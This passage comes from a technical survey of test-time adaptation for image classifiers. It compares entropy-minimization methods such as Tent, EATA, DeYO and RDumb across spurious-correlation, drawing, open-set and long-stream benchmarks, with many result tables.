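c · ŷ · v(x) · (m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average factors of the two classes in the test data. If the result is negative, the step brings the classes closer together, and Lee and colleagues call the image harmful.

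For example, a colour factor for ColoredMNIST could equal 1 for the colour associated with class +1 in training. In the test images, 10% of class +1 and 90% of class −1 have this colour, a difference of −0.8. We assume the difference for a shape factor is +0.8.

- An image with shape 0.3 and colour 1, predicted as +1, gives 0.3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.56. It is harmful.
- An image with shape 0.9 and colour 0, also predicted as +1, gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It is helpful.

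If the weight on colour is 0.6 times the weight on shape, both images have the same score and therefore the same entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Even a correct prediction can be harmful. For example, shape 0.9 with colour 1 gives −0.08.

The argument fits Waterbirds less well. In its test set, each background is equally common for both bird types, so the background's contribution is zero instead of negative. Misclassified birds can still cause harm through their shape. If the model predicts "waterbird" for a landbird on water, the update also associates the landbird's shape with "waterbird", which raises the "waterbird" score for other landbirds. Lee and colleagues omit such factors from their approximation because they assume these factors are close to zero in confident predictions.

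### DeYO

DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object") applies its shape test to each image as follows.

1. The model predicts a class ŷ and computes the entropy H. DeYO skips the image if H exceeds half the maximum, 0.5 log C. With two classes, this leaves predictions with a confidence above about 89%.
2. DeYO cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffles the 16 patches. This breaks up the object's outline but keeps local detail such as feathers, leaves and ripples.
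3. The model processes the shuffled image x′. DeYO computes how far the probability of the original class has fallen, the pseudo-label probability difference: PLPD = p(x)_ŷ − p(x′)_ŷ. It skips the image if the fall is below a threshold, 0.5 for the two-class datasets and 0.2 or 0.3 for ImageNet-C.
4. Each remaining image gets the weight exp(0.4 log C − H) + exp(PLPD), which is larger for low entropy and for a large fall.
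5. DeYO takes a gradient step on the weighted entropy, changing only the normalization layers.

Suppose the model makes these two predictions with the same confidence:

| | Waterbird on water, predicted "waterbird" | Waterbird on land, predicted "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same class after shuffling | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Fall in probability | 0.68 | 0.05 |
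| Result | Kept, with a weight of 3.2 | Rejected |

The prediction for the first image depended on how its parts were arranged. For the second image, scattered pieces of forest were enough for the model to predict "landbird", so DeYO does not reinforce that prediction.

In the worst group of Waterbirds, ranking images by the fall in probability worked far better than ranking them by entropy, with an area under the risk–coverage curve of 14.8%. DeYO was the only method in the table to improve worst-group accuracy on either dataset.

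The methods were not compared under quite the same settings. Lee and colleagues raised DeYO's learning rate fivefold on Waterbirds because it skips so many images, and they turned off its entropy filter on ColoredMNIST. The exact threshold for the fall matters less. Worst-group accuracy was between 71.7% and 74.8% at every threshold they tried from 0.2 to 0.7, but at a threshold of zero it was 58.8%, below the unadapted model.

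### Which parts of the method matter

Lee and colleagues also tested the filters and weights separately. The Waterbirds column appears to show worst-group accuracies. The paper's table labels them as averages, but they match its worst-group results. The ImageNet-C column shows the average at severity 5.

| Images used | Weights | Waterbirds | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Tent) | None | 55.3% | 43.1% |
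| Low entropy | None | 54.9% | 44.3% |
| Large fall | None | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| Low entropy and large fall | None | 62.6% | 44.7% |
| Low entropy | Both | 57.6% | 47.6% |
| Large fall | Both | 76.0% | 48.4% |
| Low entropy and large fall (DeYO) | Both | 73.1% | 48.6% |

On Waterbirds, selecting images by the fall in probability accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the entropy filter makes the result worse. On ImageNet-C, the choice of filter makes little difference when both weights are used.

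How DeYO alters the image also matters. Covering the centre of the image worked about as well as shuffling patches on Waterbirds, where the birds are in the middle. Shuffling single pixels helped less. When Lee and colleagues tried AugMix, a set of milder alterations that leave the object intact, worst-group accuracy dropped to 60.8% on Waterbirds and 4.2% on ColoredMNIST. The benefit thus comes from destroying the object rather than from testing stability in general.

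### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C does not deliberately link class to background, and DeYO's advantage on it was small under ordinary conditions. At severity 5, a ResNet-50 with batch normalization reached 48.6% accuracy with DeYO and 47.8% with EATA.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many predictions were right before adaptation on Gaussian noise at severity 5:

| | Small fall after shuffling | Large fall after shuffling |
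|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 9.9% of 42,095 images | 33.7% of 1,513 images |
| Low entropy | 33.5% of 1,426 images | 49.1% of 4,966 images |

Low entropy indicates correctness here, as it generally does on corrupted photographs, and a large fall in the predicted class's probability adds some information. Selecting by entropy alone would give a set in which 45.6% of the predictions are right. DeYO's second test raises this to 49.1%, so about half of the predictions DeYO reinforces at the start are still wrong.

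The gains were larger when the images arrived sorted by class. DeYO averaged 62.3% on the vision transformer, compared with 54.8% for SAR. But on fog, the ResNet-50 with group normalization averaged 39.7% with a spread of 27.4 points between runs, so some runs probably collapsed. On zoom blur, the same model's average fell from 24.9% to 13.2%.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports a similar instability across five runs of DeYO on severe zoom blur, with one image per update and only the random seed changed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Even with filtering by shape, then, the final entropy does not reliably indicate accuracy.

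### When shape is the wrong test

DeYO assumes that a correct prediction depends on the object's overall shape. Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST suit this assumption because their misleading features, background and colour, largely survive shuffling. On other data, correct predictions can depend on features other than overall shape, and wrong predictions can depend on shape.

DeYO rejects good predictions when local detail is enough to identify the class. A zebra's stripes remain visible in shuffled patches, so the probability of "zebra" may hardly fall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Texture also helps identify tissue type, which may be why DeYO lowered a ResNet's accuracy on the Histopantum slides. Small objects cause a similar problem. In an image 224 pixels wide, each patch is 56 pixels wide, and a bird that fits inside one patch keeps its shape after shuffling.

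DeYO keeps bad predictions when the misleading feature has its own shape. If waterbirds often appeared next to boats in training, a model might rely on the boat, and shuffling would destroy the boat along with the bird. Similarly, if a model mistakes a landbird for a gull because of its outline, shuffling would destroy that outline. Shuffled images are also unlike anything in the training data, so a model might assign most of them to one class. If that class were "landbird", the probability of "waterbird" would fall sharply for nearly every image predicted to be a waterbird, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

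*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked DeYO's selections against the true labels on four datasets. The paper reports that DeYO selected about 14% of the images in ImageNet-C, and that only 60–70% of those predictions were correct. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO selected 28% of the images. Its predictions were correct for just over half of these, or 15% of all images in the dataset.

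Their method, DualTTA, adds a second test, which slightly changes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer. This alters colour, contrast and texture but should preserve the object. If a prediction changes a lot under patch shuffling but little under the style change, DualTTA lowers its entropy. If the opposite holds, it raises the entropy to weaken a prediction that is probably wrong.

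The second test can catch predictions that depend on superficial style, but it may miss those based on the background, because a forest is still recognizable after a slight change in colour and contrast. If the model still predicts "landbird" after both the shuffling and the change of style, DualTTA puts the image in neither of its groups. It therefore leaves the confident error out of the update but doesn't correct it.

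## Drawings of familiar objects and objects with no class

In Waterbirds, the birds looked the same in training and test images, and one of the two classes was always correct. Other semantic shifts change how objects look, as drawings do, or introduce objects that belong to none of the model's classes. The model can still be both confident and right about a drawing, but any prediction it makes for an object outside its classes is wrong, however confident.

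### Paintings and sketches

Entropy minimization can help a model classify drawings. In the 2022 paper that introduced EATA, Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with batch normalization to the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R.

| Method | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8% |
| Tent, with the original parameters restored after every update | 61.0% |
| New statistics only | 59.7% |
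| Tent | 57.7% |
| EATA's filter | 54.5% |

The filter did best although it updated the model on only about half the images.

New normalization statistics account for 4.1 points of Tent's 6.1-point gain, and the entropy updates account for the other 2.0. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the same two steps improved this kind of network by 15.5 and 9.1 points. The gains on sketches are probably smaller because rescaling cannot restore the texture that a sketch lacks.

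Rusak and colleagues had found a similar improvement in 2021, from 63.8% to 56.1%, with their tuned version of entropy minimization. The method also helped EfficientNet-L2, a network with about 18 times as many parameters, trained on 300 million additional images. That network's error on ImageNet-R fell from 23.5% to 19.7%.

### Six styles in ImageNet-D

ImageNet-R mixes its styles, so adaptation could fail on one style without this being visible in the average. Rusak and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, ImageNet-D, which separates its images into six styles. It contains the 164 classes from DomainNet, an older collection, that match classes in ImageNet. When several ImageNet classes match one DomainNet class, any of them counts as correct. For a picture of a bird, for example, the network may choose any of 39 bird classes.

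The table shows error rates. Rusak and colleagues chose the settings for entropy minimization on corrupted photographs and left them unchanged for the drawings.

| Style | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, new statistics | ResNet-50, entropy minimization | EfficientNet-L2, unadapted | EfficientNet-L2, entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40.1% | 41.1% | 38.4% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
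| Paintings | 65.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| Clip art | 76.0% | 70.2% | 65.1% | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| Sketches | 82.0% | 78.3% | 75.8% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Infographics | 89.6% | 88.2% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 91.3% |
| Quick line drawings | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Entropy minimization reduced both networks' errors on the first four styles, including sketches, where the ResNet-50 was wrong 82% of the time. On the quick line drawings, new statistics improved the ResNet-50 slightly, but the entropy updates then reversed half of that improvement. EfficientNet-L2 got worse on the last two styles.

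Rusak and colleagues also tested six ResNet-50s trained on stylized, noisy or otherwise altered images. All six improved on infographics, as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. On the line drawings, entropy minimization gave a higher error than new statistics alone for five of the seven networks (these six and the ordinary one). The network with the lowest error under new statistics had the largest increase, from 95.3% to 98.5%.

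### Source accuracy and the kind of shift

Rusak and colleagues suggest that adaptation fails when a model starts with so many errors that its own predictions are poor training targets. This fits the line drawings, but accuracy before adaptation does not fully explain the results on infographics. The ResNet-50 classified 10.4% of the infographics correctly before adaptation and 14.2% after. EfficientNet-L2 started more than twice as accurate, at 22.1%, but fell to 8.7%.

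The kind of shift does not explain the result by itself either, because both networks received the same infographics. The outcome also differed between networks on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A. Training a ResNet-50 on its own predicted labels raised its accuracy only from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of chance. EfficientNet-L2 misclassified only 16.5% of the same photographs before adaptation, and entropy minimization lowered its error to 15.5%.

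How much a low source accuracy matters depends on the kind of shift. On severe Gaussian noise, new statistics alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 15.5%. On the quick line drawings, they raised it only from 0.8% to 2.2%, so the entropy updates start from far fewer correct predictions.

The ResNet-50 also makes systematic mistakes on ImageNet-D, often labeling clip art and paintings as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope". These labels match the style of the picture instead of the object in it. An infographic about birds may well look like a web page, but only "bird" counts as correct. If "website" already has the highest predicted probability, lowering the entropy raises the probability of that wrong label further.

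The ResNet-50 chose an ImageNet class with no counterpart in ImageNet-D for about three quarters of both the infographics and the line drawings. Of its remaining predictions, 40.7% were correct for infographics and 3.3% for line drawings. The higher accuracy on infographics may be why the updates still helped there. Rusak and colleagues did not give the same breakdown for EfficientNet-L2, so it is unclear whether its failure on infographics was a collapse towards classes such as "website".

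Better settings might have prevented that failure, but Rusak and colleagues' one attempt to find them did not help. They chose the settings for each style by testing on the other five, and both networks did worse on average than with the settings from corrupted photographs.

### What unknown classes do to adaptation

A model trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset may label a guardrail or a garbage truck as road, because it has no class for either. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023), Lee, Das and colleagues examined what happens when a model adapts to such images. They are a different team from the one behind DeYO, and they say they were the first to test adaptation with unknown classes among the test images.

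Every batch contained equal numbers of known and unknown images. For models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the unknown images were photographs of house numbers. For models trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the unknown images came from ImageNet-O, a set of images outside ImageNet's classes. Known and unknown images had the same corruption, and the model went through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

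The error rates below are computed only on the known images, so unknown images affect them only by changing the model. Each cell gives the error without unknown images in the stream, then the error with them.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.3 / 18.3 | 46.8 / 46.8 | 76.7 / 76.7 |
| New statistics only | 14.5 / 15.7 | 39.3 / 42.7 | 61.9 / 63.0 |
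| Tent | 12.6 / 27.8 | 36.0 / 45.3 | 68.5 / 80.9 |
| EATA | 12.4 / 25.5 | 36.4 / 54.2 | 59.0 / 61.7 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the house numbers caused Tent to raise the error instead of lowering it. They also distort the normalization statistics, but this raised the error by only 1.2 points, compared with 15.2 points for Tent. Most of the harm therefore comes from the entropy updates.

An update on a house number makes the model more confident in whichever class it already favors, such as "truck", although no class is correct. Because all images share the same scales and shifts, the house numbers, which make up half of each batch, also change the predictions for cats and ships in arbitrary directions. House numbers resemble one another much more than images of the known classes do, so their gradients may also add up instead of cancelling, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

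EATA's filter worked very well on ImageNet-R but gave little protection on the CIFAR datasets, and on CIFAR-100-C EATA did worse than Tent. An entropy threshold removes an unknown image only if the model is unsure about it. Lee and colleagues found that fixed thresholds on entropy or confidence let most images through, including many that the model predicted wrongly. On TinyImageNet-C, however, EATA kept the error below that of new statistics alone, so how well the filter works depends on the images.

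Tent also did worse than new statistics even when TinyImageNet-C contained no unknown images, which suggests its learning rate was too high. In a separate test on this dataset, Lee and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, and Tent's error fell from 89.9% to 63.8%.

### Comparing confidence before and after adaptation

Lee and colleagues' remedy keeps a copy of the original model and compares its confidence with that of the adapted one.

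1. The original model predicts a class c for the image and gives it the probability p_before.
2. The adapted model gives the same class c the probability p_after.
3. The image takes part in the entropy update only if p_after ≥ p_before.

If the original model gave "cat" a probability of 0.70, the method keeps the image when the adapted model raises that to 0.85 and leaves it out when the adapted model lowers it to 0.55.

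The probability can fall because the model's parameters also change in response to all the other images. Lee and colleagues call this influence the "wisdom of crowds". They argue that correct predictions produce similar gradients, which dominate the parameter updates, and that a wrong prediction loses confidence because its gradient points in a different direction.

They tested the argument on CIFAR-10-C by comparing gradients between images with the same predicted class. The gradients of two correct predictions were more similar than those of a correct and a wrong one. After running Tent through the 15 corruptions 50 times, they measured how well two scores separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC was 0.58 for the adapted model's confidence and 0.89 for the change in confidence.

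After 50 rounds with house numbers in the stream, the adapted model's confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. It separated correct predictions from unknown images with an AUROC of only 0.51, while the change in confidence reached 0.84. This comparison favours the change in confidence, because Tent had badly damaged the adapted model by then, and the change in confidence also uses the undamaged original model. Lee and colleagues did not include the original model's confidence in their comparison, although it is just as easy to compute.

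After one round with unknown images, the rule reduced Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.8% to 14.9%. Averaged over the three datasets, the error was 39.3% with the rule and 40.5% with new statistics alone.

| Method, average of the three datasets after 50 rounds | Known images only | Half unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| New statistics only | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| Tent | 62.1% | 89.9% |
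| Tent with the rule | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| EATA | 46.3% | 81.4% |
| EATA with the rule | 37.4% | 40.1% |

With unknown images present, the error was 40.49% for Tent with the rule and 40.47% for new statistics alone. The rule prevented a severe failure, but entropy minimization then added nothing to the benefit of the new statistics. The same happened when Lee and colleagues adapted a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Ten rounds of Tent lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions to 33.1%. With the rule, the overlap was 44.74%, compared with 44.71% for TTN, which only adjusts the normalization statistics.

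Their loss also contains a second term, which encourages the average prediction to spread over all classes, so the rule may not account for the whole improvement. Even with the rule, SWR, which updates all the network's parameters, had an error of 72.6% on CIFAR-10-C after 50 rounds with house numbers.

The rule works only when most of the crowd's predictions are correct. In the one-feature example with a shift of 3, wrong predictions dominate near the boundary and push it down. If the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, the model's confidence on an image of class A at x = 1, which it wrongly assigns to B, rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, so the rule keeps that image. The model's confidence on a correctly classified image of A at x = −1 falls from 98.2% to 88.1%, so the rule leaves that one out. Under such a shift, the rule would remove the predictions that could correct the model. Lee and colleagues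 acknowledge that the crowd does not guarantee correct updates.

### Raising the entropy of unknown images

Later methods try to make the model less confident about unknown images instead of only leaving them out. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) studies models that combine several kinds of input. It reports that methods detect unknown classes better when the entropy gap between known and unknown samples is larger. Tent does not widen this gap because it lowers the entropy of both, and methods that update only on confident samples also have trouble widening it. The paper's method, AEO, weights each sample according to its entropy to lower the entropy of known samples and raise that of unknown ones.

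This only works if the method can identify which samples are unknown, and entropy alone does not identify them reliably. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) point out that severe corruption can make a model's prediction for a known object uncertain, while some unknown objects get confident predictions. Their method, UAPA, therefore combines two scores.

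1. A frozen copy of the original model turns the image into a feature vector g. The last layer has a weight vector w_c for each class c, and the first score is 1 − max_c cos(g, w_c). It is high if the image resembles none of the known classes.
2. The second score measures how uncertain the current model's output is, relative to the other images in the batch.
3. UAPA takes a weighted average of the two scores and treats the image as unknown if the result exceeds a threshold.
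4. The update lowers entropy for the images it treats as known and raises it for the others. An additional term pulls the features of known images towards a typical feature vector for their predicted class and pushes those of unknown images away from all classes.

Suppose both scores count equally and the threshold is 0.5. A truck in thick fog might score 0.2 for dissimilarity and 0.6 for uncertainty, averaging 0.4. A house number that the model confidently calls a truck might score 0.8 and 0.4, averaging 0.6. UAPA would sort both correctly, whereas uncertainty alone would rank the foggy truck as more suspicious.

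Hu and colleagues evaluated UAPA with the open-set classification rate, which is high only if a model both classifies known images correctly and ranks them above unknown ones. UAPA beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 2.1 percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and 1.3 on TinyImageNet-C. These gains are modest, partly because some competitors already treat known and unknown images differently. UniEnt, for example, also raises the entropy of images it classifies as unknown.

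Sorting errors do more harm when a method raises entropy than when it only filters images out. If a filter mistakes a foggy truck for an unknown object, the model learns nothing from that image, whereas UAPA would make the model less confident in a prediction that may well have been right. The uncertainty score is also relative to the other images in the batch, so the same truck could fall on either side of the threshold in different batches.

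### Hyperparameters, models and kinds of shift

Studies of adaptation use different settings, networks and data, so it is hard to tell whether the shift caused a failure. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark to control for these differences. It includes corrupted photographs, drawings, newly collected photographs, and the misleading backgrounds and colours of Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST.

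Tent's accuracy depends heavily on its settings, even on ordinary corruption. Zhao and colleagues varied its learning rate and number of update steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, and accuracy ranged from 73.7% down to 14.5%, where chance is 10%. At a learning rate of 0.005, accuracy was 73.3% with one step per batch but 33.7% with five.

Choosing settings can be difficult even with true labels. Zhao and colleagues tried using them with SHOT, a method that lowers entropy while keeping the predictions diverse. For each batch, they used the labels to pick the number of update steps that gave the highest accuracy. This helped on the first few batches, but accuracy then dropped quickly because the best model for one batch had adapted too closely to it and was a poor starting point for the next.

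The effect of adaptation also depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues found that the network's original accuracy and the properties of its features both matter, and that training on heavily altered images, which usually makes networks more robust, can make adaptation less effective. Rusak and colleagues' results only partly support the second finding. On ImageNet-C, their ResNet-50 trained on such images gained less from adaptation than the ordinary one but still ended with a lower error. It gained more on the sketches in ImageNet-D, where its error fell from 75.2% to 63.6%, while the ordinary network's fell from 82.0% to 75.8%.

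Zhao and colleagues found that no method handled every common kind of shift, even with tuned settings and suitable networks. The methods did poorly when features were paired with different labels than in training, as in Waterbirds, and when the class frequencies changed. This suggests that better tuning alone won't fix these failures, assuming the tuned settings were close to the best possible. That is hard to establish, because even choosing settings with labels can backfire.

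Another benchmark from 2023, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compares 13 methods on five datasets of corruptions and natural shifts, using the same search procedure to choose each method's settings. It includes methods that adapt to a complete test set at once, which Zhao and colleagues left out. Guha Majumdar and Saha's 2026 tests cover only corruption.

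A mixture of shifts can also make adaptation ineffective. Rusak and colleagues tested this on WILDS, a collection of datasets from practical applications, and used labelled validation images to choose the settings. On tissue slides from a single new hospital, entropy minimization raised a network's accuracy from 63.1% to 91.6%, while new statistics alone raised it to 88.0%. Accuracy fell slightly on microscope images of cells from many experiments, from 29.7% to 29.4%, and on satellite photographs from several continents, from 52.9% to 52.2%. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixing, since one set of statistics and updates cannot suit many shifts at once.

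## Long data streams: accuracy rises, then falls

Most of the experiments so far restored the original model before each new dataset or corruption. A deployed model may never be reset, so its updates can accumulate over millions of images. Entropy minimization then often raises accuracy at first but later makes it collapse, even if the images get no harder. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied both the rise and the collapse in *The Entropy Enigma*.

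### Adapting on wrong predictions only

The usual explanation for the rise in accuracy is that confident predictions are mostly right, so strengthening them teaches the model useful features. If so, removing the correct predictions should remove most of the gain. Press and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3.

1. They split the images into a set for adaptation and a held-out set for measuring accuracy.
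2. They made seven reduced copies of the adaptation set. Each copy left out the images whose true label was among the original model's k most probable classes, with k between 1 and 50. With k = 1, this removes every image that the model classified correctly.
3. They ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out images every ten steps.

| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in held-out accuracy |
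|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| All that the model classified correctly | 10.50 points |
| All with the true label in the top ten | 7.88 points |

Tent kept 85% of its gain when it adapted only to images the model had initially misclassified. It kept 64% even when it adapted only to images for which the model had initially ranked at least ten wrong classes above the right one.

The model was more confident on the images it classified correctly. These made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images averaged about 3.65. Press and colleagues also removed images by entropy instead of correctness, and again Tent lost little accuracy without many of the low-entropy images.

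The 45% figure suggests that the gains come from the entropy updates, not from new normalization statistics. In 2022, Niu and colleagues measured only 27.6% accuracy for an unadapted ResNet-50 on the same noise. If Press and colleagues used the same kind of network, they probably counted correct predictions after replacing the statistics.

The result challenges the usual explanation because minimizing entropy strengthens the model's top prediction, and here that prediction was initially wrong for every image. Low entropy therefore could not indicate correct predictions in this set, yet the updates still improved accuracy on other images.

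The one-feature example cannot reproduce this because, after a shift of 1, more than 99% of its errors are images of class A just above the boundary. Adapting on those errors alone would push the boundary down and lower accuracy. With 1,000 classes, the errors push the boundaries in many directions, which fits the earlier suggestion that varied mistakes partly cancel out.

Wrong predictions may also carry information about the correct class. Suppose noise makes the model label a Norfolk terrier as the very similar Norwich terrier. Raising the model's confidence in that label may strengthen its response to wiry fur and short legs, features that help distinguish terriers from other dogs. The gain shrinks as k grows, which is consistent with near misses like this contributing to it. But the gain could also shrink because a larger k leaves fewer and harder images, and Press and colleagues did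 not check how similar the wrong classes were to the right ones.

Press and colleagues removed the images that the original model classified correctly. Early updates could still correct the predictions for some of the remaining images, and later updates could then strengthen those correct predictions. The experiment therefore shows that Tent can start without correct predictions, but correct predictions may still matter later.

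In an earlier, related experiment on the same noise, Niu and colleagues adapted a model on only part of the images. They found that low-entropy images helped more than high-entropy ones, and that including images with very high entropy could lower accuracy. EATA's filter relies on this finding. The two results are compatible because low-entropy images can help the most without being necessary.

### Clusters that tighten and then drift

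To study the later fall in accuracy, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, about 64 times as many as one ImageNet-C corruption usually takes. They used ImageNet-C and two newer datasets of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They called the period until accuracy peaked on each dataset the first phase and the decline afterward the second. The first phase varied in length between datasets.

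The analysis tracked the embeddings, the lists of features the network computes for each image before its final layer assigns a class. To keep the analysis manageable, it was limited to 16 broad classes that cover about 20% of the images. The k-means algorithm then grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters by distance, without using the labels.

The silhouette score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. For one image, let a be the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The score is

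s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a dataset is the average over its images. With a = 4 and b = 5, the clusters nearly touch and s is 0.2. If the cluster contracts until a = 1, s rises to 0.8.

The shift distance measures how far the clusters lie from where the network places clean images. To compute it, Press and colleagues averaged the embeddings of clean ImageNet validation images for each class. They then paired every cluster centre with one class average so that the mean distance between pairs, which is the shift distance, was as small as possible. If all the clusters moved together, away from the class averages, the silhouette score would stay the same and the shift distance would grow.

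The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy improved and while it declined. In the first phase, larger rises in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), while the shift distance hardly changed and sometimes fell. In the second phase, the shift distance grew considerably, and its growth correlated negatively with the change in accuracy (−0.79).

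The position of a cluster matters because Tent leaves the boundaries between the classes fixed. Tightening a cluster of dog images helps as long as the cluster lies in the region for "dog". If the cluster drifts into another region, the model gives all its images the same wrong label, with high confidence because the cluster is compact. Nielen and colleagues described clusters that the distribution shift had merged before adaptation, whereas here the updates move the clusters.

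Press and colleagues compare this process to the expectation–maximization algorithm, which clusters data by repeatedly estimating which cluster each point belongs to and then adjusting the clusters to fit. Tent's predictions correspond to the estimates, and its parameter updates correspond to the adjustments. The pretrained model provides good starting clusters, but Tent's updates also move the embeddings, whereas the data points in ordinary clustering stay fixed. In a simulation with movable points, good starting centres led to the right clusters. When the starting centres were shifted, the points first formed good clusters, but the clusters later mixed different classes.

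The correlations are across datasets and don't prove that drift causes the decline. The measures are also of little use in deployment, because computing the shift distance requires clean images with known classes, and finding where the first phase ends requires labels for the new images.

### Tent without resets

Accuracy can fall quickly. In 2022, Niu and colleagues ran Tent through the corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, one after another. Tent improved accuracy on every corruption when they restored the original ResNet-50 before each one. When they never restored it, accuracy dropped towards 0% after the first three corruptions, or 150,000 images. Accuracy on clean photographs dropped in the same way.

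Stream length alone does not explain such a failure. Niu and colleagues also mixed all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. At severity 3, Tent raised accuracy from 39.8% to 41.5%. At severity 5, on a stream of the same length, it reduced accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%.

*RDumb*, a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, argues that even 750,000 images are too few to tell whether a method is stable. Running the corruptions one after another also makes the difficulty jump up and down, which hides slow declines. The study therefore introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per stream. Each image has two kinds of corruption. Over the stream, one weakens in small steps while the other strengthens, much as fog might turn to rain.

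The severities are chosen so that an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy stays at about 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. Any lasting fall in an adapted model's accuracy must therefore come from the adaptation. Each level has nine streams, which differ in the order of the corruptions and the speed of change.

The table shows average accuracies for the ResNet-50. CoTTA trains the model on predictions averaged over altered copies of each image, and resets 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. ETA is EATA without its penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values.

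| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| ETA with resets (RDumb) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

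Of the seven existing methods that carry parameter changes forward, six did worse than the unadapted model on both CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. EATA was the exception, but with a vision transformer it also did worse, with 38.5% accuracy on CCC-Medium against 42.0% without adaptation. Recomputing only the normalization statistics for each batch beat the unadapted ResNet-50 at every difficulty level. Because this method carries nothing over between batches, the harm comes from accumulated updates.

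ETA's results show why the length of a test matters. ETA looked like one of the best methods on the sequence of 15 corruptions, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium, which is about as difficult and ten times as long.

### Why resetting works

The simple remedy in the last row of the table is to run ETA and restore the original parameters every 1,000 steps. At 64 images per step, a CCC stream includes about 117 resets, and no error can influence the model for more than 64,000 images.

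A reset also discards useful changes, but the model regains them quickly. On four corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval therefore matters little as long as it is well above 200 steps. Accuracy on these corruptions was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

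Resetting cannot help if the early updates reduce accuracy. On CCC-Hard, a Swin vision transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with adaptation and resets every 1,000 steps.

The toy model in *RDumb* can reproduce the rise and fall. In the case that collapses, the shift adds strong noise almost at right angles to the direction that separates the two classes. Tent first changes the scales so that the model separates the classes better. But noise can also lower entropy, because large noise values produce large scores and confident predictions even though the noise is unrelated to the class. The updates therefore continue past the point of highest accuracy until the model relies on the noise. With weaker noise, they stop near that point.

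The toy model also predicts that the adapted parameters keep growing, and *RDumb* confirmed this with a ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium. The growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, so parameter size gives no early warning.

The problem may not appear at all on small datasets. *RDumb* ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5 without a collapse. In 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha also saw no decline on the shorter CIFAR-10-C stream described earlier, where EATA's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points when a corruption came back. The stream's short length cannot be the only reason for this stability, since Tent did not collapse on a far longer one from the same dataset.

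### Long-stream results from 2025 and 2026

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) re-ran many methods on the CCC streams. One was ROID, which also did well on the tissue slides. ASR is the paper's own method.

| Method, ResNet-50 | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
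| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| SAR | 37.9% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
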